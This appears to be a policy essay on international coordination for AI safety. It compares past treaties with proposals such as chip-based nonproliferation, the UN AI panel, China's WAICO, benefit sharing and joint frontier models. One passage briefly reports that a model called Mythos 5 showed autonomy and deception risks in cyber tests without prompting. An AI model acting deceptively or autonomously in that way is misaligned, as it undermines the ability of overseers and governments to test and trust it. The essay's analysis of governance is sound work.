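
The UN climate convention of 1992 rests on "common but differentiated responsibilities", the idea that every country should act but richer countries that have polluted more should do more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this strictly by setting binding limits only for industrialised countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, all countries accepted limits, but each sets its own, and many developing countries made part of their pledge conditional on receiving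 finance.

Money has regularly caused delay. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020, and by the OECD's count they reached it in 2022. Critics dispute that count because much of the total consists of loans. In 2024 developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year and were promised at least $300 billion a year by 2035. The ozone fund pays an agreed list of costs from one account, whereas climate finance comes from many agencies, banks and private investors, and there is no agreed rule for what counts. Donors and recipients can therefore disagree about whether donors kept their promise in a given year.

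In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026), who heads the UN climate secretariat, reports that the climate talks in Antalya in November 2026 ended without consensus on the main political text, although governments agreed on some narrower matters, including the Adaptation Fund. He lists better access to finance among the issues left for 2027. He also says that current pledges, if countries carry them out, would limit warming to about 2.6°C, compared with well over 4°C without international cooperation.

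Cheaper substitutes may have contributed as much to that improvement as the treaties did. According to Stiell, more than 90% of new renewable power projects now produce electricity more cheaply than the fossil-fuel equivalent, and a country that builds solar farms because they cost less isn't really giving anything up.

### What the working bargains had in common

The ozone treaty worked best, and it had three advantages that the other treaties had only in part. Both sides could check the payment, countries had substitutes for what they gave up, and the rich countries needed poorer ones to take part, because growing use of CFCs in China and India could have cancelled out their efforts.

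The climate case suggests that needing other countries' restraint is not enough to make such a trade work. Rich countries need India and Indonesia to limit their emissions at least as much as they once needed them to avoid CFCs, but the cost is far larger and the payment far harder to check. The influenza case shows how quickly a need can disappear once the leading countries have another source. The nuclear treaty is an exception, because restraint mostly held even though the promises to countries without weapons were vague. This was probably because inspectors could check for restraint and because alliances gave some of the countries most likely to build weapons another source of security.

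This pattern comes from only four cases, and people who study treaties remember the ones that governments signed. Failed attempts to trade access for restraint might have had the same features. The treaties also required sacrifices of very different sizes, which alone could explain most of the pattern. Replacing a refrigerant, for example, is far easier than replacing coal.

### Whether the nuclear comparison works for AI

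Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the most detailed case for copying the nuclear bargain, with advanced chips in place of uranium. An international agency would set safety standards, check that countries followed them and help spread the benefits of AI. Member countries would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that complied. Belfield argues that chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear supplies, because fewer companies make them. Each nuclear item on the suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country can't stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long.

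Critics of the comparison, including Afina and Lewis, Watson, and Drexel and Depp, have raised three objections between them, which Belfield answers in turn.

1. *Governments do not agree on the danger, as they did about nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957.* Belfield replied that the key states agreed to a remarkable degree and that tests would settle more of the question. The first half of that reply has aged badly, since governments dropped the warnings from their summit declarations in 2025 and 2026. The second half has held up better, because Britain's institute has produced the kind of evidence Belfield hoped for.
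2. *AI is software, which nobody can lock up like plutonium.* Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for training one, which takes huge data centres that outsiders can see.
3. *The IAEA has failed.* Belfield answers that most assessments find the opposite. The agency has 178 members, though it took 13 years to agree its model for inspections.

The most serious objection is that AI models are software, and copying one costs almost nothing. Every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, so inspectors who track the material can limit the number of bombs as long as they keep watching. Controls on chips can slow the training of a dangerous model, but once its developer or a thief publishes the weights, the controls can only limit how many copies people run and how fast. Belfield also notes that the scheme assumes the most capable models will keep needing far more computing power.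 Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips than their American rivals, which weakens that assumption without refuting it.

Singh's objection would also apply to a chip agreement. Belfield acknowledges that people may criticise such an agreement, like the NPT, for unfairly dividing countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. The proposal probably leaves out China, at least at first, and its most ambitious part is a project by the United States and its allies to build frontier AI themselves.

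*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a Chinese-led report, praises the IAEA for combining strict inspections with technical help, and calls for a global system centred on the United Nations. But it attacks export controls as a zero-sum policy that makes countries less willing to cooperate, while Belfield would use those controls to enforce the bargain. Both favour the nuclear model, but they disagree about the power to refuse supplies, which made that model enforceable.

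### Payment, substitutes and leverage in AI

A country promised AI in return for restraint can fairly easily count the chips it receives and test whether a data centre works. Access to a model is harder to rely on, because the supplier can withdraw it or quietly offer a weaker version, and after June 2026 any government would want more than a promise. Downloadable weights would be the most reliable form of access but the hardest to combine with safety. Chips that must be replaced every few years are a compromise, because the country holds the hardware but the supplier can still stop the next shipment. The American deals with the Gulf states already work roughly like this, although their conditions concern China more than safety.

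An AI agreement would probably need more money than the ozone treaty. The $695 million for ozone in 2027–2029 is about $232 million a year for all developing countries together, slightly less than India alone plans to spend each year on its AI mission.

Substitutes look more promising. If the leaders slowed frontier development, importers would still have existing models, which may be good enough for a clinic or a tax office. If the aim were to keep untested models off the market, a tested model a few months older would handle most of the same tasks. Cyber defence is the exception, because defenders have no substitute for the newest model if criminals have it.

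Restraint would be hard to verify. Inspectors could detect a very large training run from its electricity use, much as they can detect an enrichment plant, but they would have no equivalent of the air sampling used to detect nuclear activity if someone ran a forbidden model in a rented office. Countries could therefore agree to control large data centres with some hope of checking compliance, but they would mostly have to trust each other not to use a published model.

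Except for those that make lithography machines or memory chips, most trailing countries have little that the leaders cannot replace. Local data gives them little leverage because text in Luganda or Khmer, like a virus sequence, is valuable only until somebody copies it. Even a small country with cheap electricity could cause trouble by becoming what Belfield calls a "compute haven", where developers go to escape the rules. The leaders could pay it not to, but refusing to sell it chips would cost them less.

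For the rest, Love's advice about vaccines seems the most useful. A government cannot see how a Californian company trained its model, but it can decide whether hospitals, banks and ministries in its own country may buy it. Kenya would gain little by setting conditions alone, but developers would find it harder to ignore a group of countries that bought a lot of AI together and asked for the same safety evidence and guarantee of supply. These conditions would not affect developers that give their models away, as many Chinese companies do.

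## What has been tried and proposed for international coordination

Governments are taking three separate approaches. The United Nations runs a scientific panel and a yearly meeting, China has founded a new organisation, and the United States offers technology to partners on terms it sets. All three promise something to countries behind the frontier, but by December 2026 none had placed a binding safety duty on frontier developers.

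| Track | What it offers | What it asks | Who has joined | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Independent evidence and a place in the discussion | Little beyond turning up | Nearly 170 states attended | A preliminary report and one meeting |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Training, open models, contacts between suppliers and users | Signature and ratification | 38 countries | A founding agreement, which China has ratified |
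| American programmes | Chips, models, finance, volunteer engineers | Security rules, barriers to diversion to China, sometimes investment | Mostly individual partners, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Approved chip sales and several new schemes |

### A panel and a dialogue at the United Nations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a comprehensive one for 2027, according to the UN (2026). The panel said that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, spoke of risks "to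 our species".

This is close to the disinterested warning that would test the trust explanation, since the panel sells no models and no single government controls it. But it will not satisfy everyone. In Geneva, Song Haitao, a panel member who runs an AI institute in Shanghai, presented the panel's work on governance. According to Xinhua, he said that poorer countries lack the capacity to test and audit AI, that China was helping them through the UN, and that open-source AI was an important route for them. All of this may be true, but it is also Chinese policy, so an American official could discount it.

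Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July. More than 4,200 people attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). The written statements showed much less agreement. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the statements from Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. Three legal scholars compared the statements for EJIL: Talk! and found very little in them about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. They thought only one recurring theme, universal access to AI, could produce real commitments.

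If governments ignored warnings mainly because they came from companies, the panel's report should have changed their statements at the meeting. It apparently did not, but the report came out only five days before the meeting, and many delegations had probably drafted their statements already. The next session, in New York in May 2027, will be a fairer test.

The influence explanation also fits what happened in Geneva. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). Most delegations could not change that, but they could ask for a share of the benefits. Guterres had already promised proposals to help countries build AI capacity and "share in its rewards" (UN, 2026).

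### China's cooperation organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed by the end of the month. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 members, which include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. The organisation is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. According to Xinhua, it had 38 members by November, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. It had not yet begun full operation.

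WAICO has three priorities: building AI capacity, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work. The agreement also mentions reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but neither testing models nor reporting incidents is one of the three priorities. China's own safety framework shows that it knows of the dangers, but through WAICO it has chosen to offer other countries help with building and obtaining AI.

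The offer suits countries that fear being cut off. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said in October that every country should have the capacity to develop AI independently, and cited a Chinese progress report that treats access as the starting point and independent development as the goal (China News Service (2026)). The most useful part of the offer is cheap or free open models, which nobody can withdraw. The timing also helped. On 17 June, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join. The American order against Anthropic's models had come five days earlier, and the G7 was discussing access for "trusted partners" (Stan (2026)).

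The rest of the offer is modest so far. China promised 5,000 training places for developing countries at its 2026 AI conference, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). If all of them went to the organisation's 37 other members, each would get about 135. That could transform a small regulator but would have little effect on Indonesia's labour market. SESEC also asks whether members will adopt Chinese technical standards, which would replace one form of dependence with another.

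A country can join without rejecting safety or siding with China. Kenya also helped found the international network of safety institutes, and both Kenya and Brazil have strict AI bills in committee. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are not among the first 37 members. The two Gulf states have large American chip deals to protect, but none of the three countries has had to explain its absence.

### Access on American terms

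Besides the financing, volunteers and exports that Michael Kratsios offered in New Delhi in February, the American package included a National Champions Initiative to integrate partner countries' companies with American AI systems. According to IAPS, Kratsios defined sovereignty as owning and using the best technology while following one's own "national destiny", with the United States as a partner. A country that rents an American model could be sovereign under that definition, but after the June order its access would also depend on Washington's agreement.

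The conditions, as in the Gulf chip deals, are about loyalty and security much more than safety. Trailing countries may also have to compete harder for this access. In May 2026, a month before the American order, Leicht, in *Cut Off*, predicted that three pressures would make frontier access scarce:

- Developers and governments will restrict dangerous models, and also try to stop foreign rivals from training on their outputs.
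- Chips are in short supply. Another customer costs a software company almost nothing, but every request to a frontier model uses computing power that someone else wants.
- Once Washington controls access to models, it will be tempted to use that control in disputes about trade or defence.

He expects last year's capabilities to keep getting cheaper, but not the newest ones. If he is right, a small market gives a buyer less leverage over an AI lab than it would over an ordinary software company.

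Leicht suggests that allies offer cheap power for American data centres in return for contracts that guarantee frontier access. A company that broke its contract would lose the electricity for an expensive data centre, so it would have a strong reason to lobby against any order from Washington to break it. This would give the weaker side leverage, but a country whose hospitals have power cuts has no spare electricity to offer.

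### Benefit sharing in return for safety commitments

Benefit sharing could turn these offers into a safety agreement in which countries that lead in AI provide access, money or skills, and the recipients accept rules in return. Recipients might agree to secure their data centres, report serious incidents, buy only tested models and refuse to host developers avoiding regulation elsewhere.

The United States and China have come closest to discussing such a trade, with poor results. At their first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie's analysis recommends rejecting any "chips for safety" deal with China. The case for this is good, because China could count the chips it received, while the United States would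 struggle to check what Chinese labs did in return. Chinese labs also have their own reasons to avoid losing control of a model, so the United States might trade chips for precautions they would have taken anyway.

A deal with an importer such as Kenya would be easier than one with China. Kenya would need far fewer chips, and inspectors can visit a data centre or read a hospital's purchasing rules.

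The cost depends on what the leading AI countries share, and data centres would cost far more than access to a hosted model. Suppose these countries paid for a million health workers to each receive five million tokens of answers a year, or roughly 10,000 words a day. At June 2026 prices, this would cost about $125 million a year with Claude Opus 4.7 or $17 million with Kimi, excluding the cost of processing the workers' questions. Donors to the ozone fund have agreed to pay about $232 million a year, so they could afford either model.

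A government that can download a cheap Chinese model such as Kimi without conditions will not accept inspections in return for a similar model. The leading AI countries would have to offer something open models lack, such as the newest cyber defence tools, guaranteed computing power or help with running the systems.

**Checking compliance.** Many countries could not keep the promises they made. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It recommends shared methods for testing models, checking safety commitments and responding to incidents. It would make sense to fund these first, because a government with its own test engineers can show that it is complying and judge whether a supplier's warnings are true. If distrust is the problem, this would help more than another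 shipment of chips, which would not address it.

Whether sharing AI spreads the danger depends on the form of access. Publishing a model's weights carries the most risk, and offering the model as a hosted service carries the least, because the developer keeps control of it. Sharing chips falls in between, since they can run a downloaded model whose safeguards someone has removed. Testing skills are mostly defensive, though a detailed test of whether a model helps with weapons could teach an attacker something.

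Unfortunately, a hosted service is also the form of access that recipients have most reason to distrust. Contracts like Leicht's could reduce this problem for countries with energy to offer. Releasing the weights of older American models could help other countries, and it adds little danger once an existing open-weight model can do everything those models can. American companies might still refuse, because the weights would show rivals how their models work.

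### A coalition to slow the leaders down

Some safety advocates want middle powers to change how the United States and China develop AI. They have pursued regulation in the EU and Britain, a call at the UN for "red lines" that AI must not cross, and an international ban on superintelligence. They argue that a catastrophe would reach every country and that neither leader will stop alone for fear of the other, so the pressure has to come from outside. The advocacy groups Conjecture and ControlAI have published one of the few plans for doing this. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* describes it as a plan for middle powers to act together and be prepared to threaten the critical digital infrastructure of the United States, an ally of many of them.

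The earlier inequality for supporting a slowdown shows how a coalition can give small countries influence and still fail because the leading countries can punish it. Suppose ten countries, each at a quarter of the American income level, agree to act only if all ten join. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.8 years of consumption to each, and together they have a 10% chance of achieving that. Since the attempt happens only if every country joins, joining is worth 0.08 years of consumption to each. If each member would lose 0.06 years by taking part, all ten should join. But if American retaliation would raise that loss to 0.09 years, none should.

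Leicht's reply, from January 2026, partly concerns feasibility. He thinks a frontier developer that found European rules truly burdensome could ask the US government for help, and that the UN can do little about an issue when a major power objects. Foreign regulation of American technology worked best when few politicians were paying attention, as with European privacy law, but AI now gets a great deal of attention. He calls the Conjecture and ControlAI plan admirably honest about what success would take, but it offers no way to back out, and each member would gain by deserting the others.

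He also thinks the attempt does harm, because it links AI safety with foreign interference in American politics and asks governments to use their limited leverage on a global cause. He would rather see safety experts help these countries govern how AI is used: strengthen their defences against misuse, prepare for lost jobs and tax revenue, and avoid conflicts that a sudden shift in power could cause. His view is close to the influence explanation, but its conclusion is more useful than ignoring the risk.

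Leicht argues persuasively that no group of middle powers is likely to stop American AI development by threatening American infrastructure, and that the attempt could itself cause a dangerous crisis. But he doesn't show that middle powers have no leverage. He concedes that countries in the semiconductor supply chain have "real leverage", though he says that using it to halt AI would be economically suicidal. Smaller demands might not require such a damaging threat. If Sweden can get guaranteed access in return for cheap electricity, as Leicht recommends, it could also ask for prompt incident reports in the same contract.

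Events since January slightly strengthen the case for the smaller demands. The EU gained its enforcement powers in August, OpenAI and Anthropic let the EU's cybersecurity agency test their models, and the Commission has asked both companies about safety incidents. None of this slowed development, and Leicht could fairly say that the Commission has not yet imposed anything burdensome.

Governing how models are used also has no effect on how a developer trains and tests them. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, illustrates this with Mythos 5, the model Europe had been eager to get. After the model behaved alarmingly in cyber tests in July, Britain's AI Security Institute said it had never before seen autonomy and deception risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

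Governments face less of a trade-off between the two strategies than the advocacy movement Leicht was addressing. He worries about the movement's limited staff, money and reputation. A government's finance ministry can strengthen banks' defences while its diplomats ask for incident reports. A country with only a handful of AI specialists, however, would have to choose, and should probably choose its own defences.

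### A jointly built frontier model

Countries that doubt they can influence foreign developers could build a frontier model together. In an interview with Reed (2026) in June, Leicht estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and need about three million advanced chips, more than 80 times as many as the United States authorised G42 of the UAE to buy. He expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a project agreed at the end of 2027 would cost around $800 billion.

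The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford $125 billion a year between them, but their finance ministries would have to borrow for a project with no clear way to earn the money back. The more serious difficulty is that the project would depend on the United States, whose power it is meant to escape. The builders would need American chips and, at first, probably American coding agents. The US government could withhold both, or retaliate through tariffs or by limiting intelligence sharing. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, but he also thinks it is the only certain protection if frontier AI becomes as important as he fears. The alternatives are bets that the Americans will stay reliable or that cheaper models will stay close behind the frontier.

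Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", to pool computing, energy, talent and data, starting with a small group. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while others could contribute data or larger computing centres. Newer distributed training techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same model. Members would have guaranteed access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also make a safety argument, which is that members would have a say in training, for example in how far to reward honesty and how to avoid reinforcing bad behaviour.

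Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has roughly a tenth of the AI computing power operating in the United States, that distributed training does not create more chips, and that nobody has shown that its most attractive newer methods work at the scale of the largest models. They also say that a partnership would not favour safety by default. Its members would control only their own model, so if that model trailed the frontier, others outside the partnership would still make the decisions most likely to cause a catastrophe.

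The project could also make the race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, with enmity e = 1, μ = 2 and no team's capability known, the risk of disaster is zero with two teams and 33% with three. But if the third team's presence reduced enmity among all three to two thirds, the risk would return to zero. A democratic partnership might reduce enmity with Washington if the two shared safety research and accepted the same tests. It would probably increase enmity if Washington saw it as an attempt to escape American control, as Leicht expects.

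Partner governments that had borrowed $500 billion would be under great pressure to show results, and training a model at sites in several countries would give thieves more places to steal it from. The risk of adding a racer would be lower if, before starting, the partners agreed to accept outside testing and to stop at set danger thresholds. Without such terms, the project should count as an access policy with some possible safety benefits. Leicht calls fear of another racer a bad reason for safety advocates to hold back support and prefers the economic objections. Judging by the race models, this fear seems reasonable but not decisive.

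### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

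OpenAI addressed the proposal to labs, so no trailing government has been asked to sign anything. Many of these governments would still be affected, because their companies would wait longer for better models and their own developers might one day reach the limit. The idea suits them better than an ordinary pause in one respect, because developers below the limit could keep catching up while the leaders waited.

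Trailing countries would need three conditions met before accepting such limits, and labs can't meet them just by agreeing among themselves. The limits would have to cover models that labs use internally. Otherwise a company or its government could keep a far stronger model for itself while everyone else thought development had stopped. Chinese developers would have to take part, or the limits would soon restrict only American developers. And someone other than the leading labs would have to decide which safeguards are adequate, since an incumbent could set a standard that only incumbents can meet.

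The measure also has to be hard to cheat. Anyone can calculate a downloaded model's perplexity on a chosen text, but outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to do this for a closed model. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, replying in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Governments such as Kenya's or Indonesia's would have little reason to give anything up for a limit that two leading labs cannot agree how to measure.

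If passing a limit required years of work on safeguards, countries without good models would want secure access to all models below it. The labs could offer this at fairly low risk, since they would already have judged those models safe enough to use.

### Which disagreements can be traded

Governments could settle many of their disputes by bargaining. They can divide the cost of training and computing, choose how many days a developer has to report an incident, or give developing countries equal votes on a fund's board, as the ozone treaty did. Disputes over human rights are harder to settle, but governments that differ widely on the subject still adopted two UN resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024.

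Two disputes block a general agreement, and trailing countries cannot settle either of them. The United States rejects international authority over its AI developers, and China wants relief from export controls that many Americans regard as the basis of their lead. A payment to Kenya or a training centre in Indonesia would not change either position. This supports the influence explanation for global limits on frontier development, but supports it much less for incident reporting or conditions on government purchases.

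Open weights are the hardest issue for trailing countries. A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would remove the one form of frontier access that no foreign government can cut off. Guaranteed hosted access might compensate them, but only if they trusted the guarantee, and the events of June 2026 gave them good reason not to. They might accept a narrower rule. For example, developers could withhold weights only when an agreed test showed that a model could give serious help with biological weapons, which would leave medical and farming models unrestricted.

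Governments that disagree about how fast AI will progress could still agree to strict limits on any model that passes a high danger threshold. A government that expects progress to level off should be willing to promise such limits because it expects never to have to apply them. A government that expects rapid progress should want the same promise because it expects the limits to be needed. Both governments must trust whoever tests the models.
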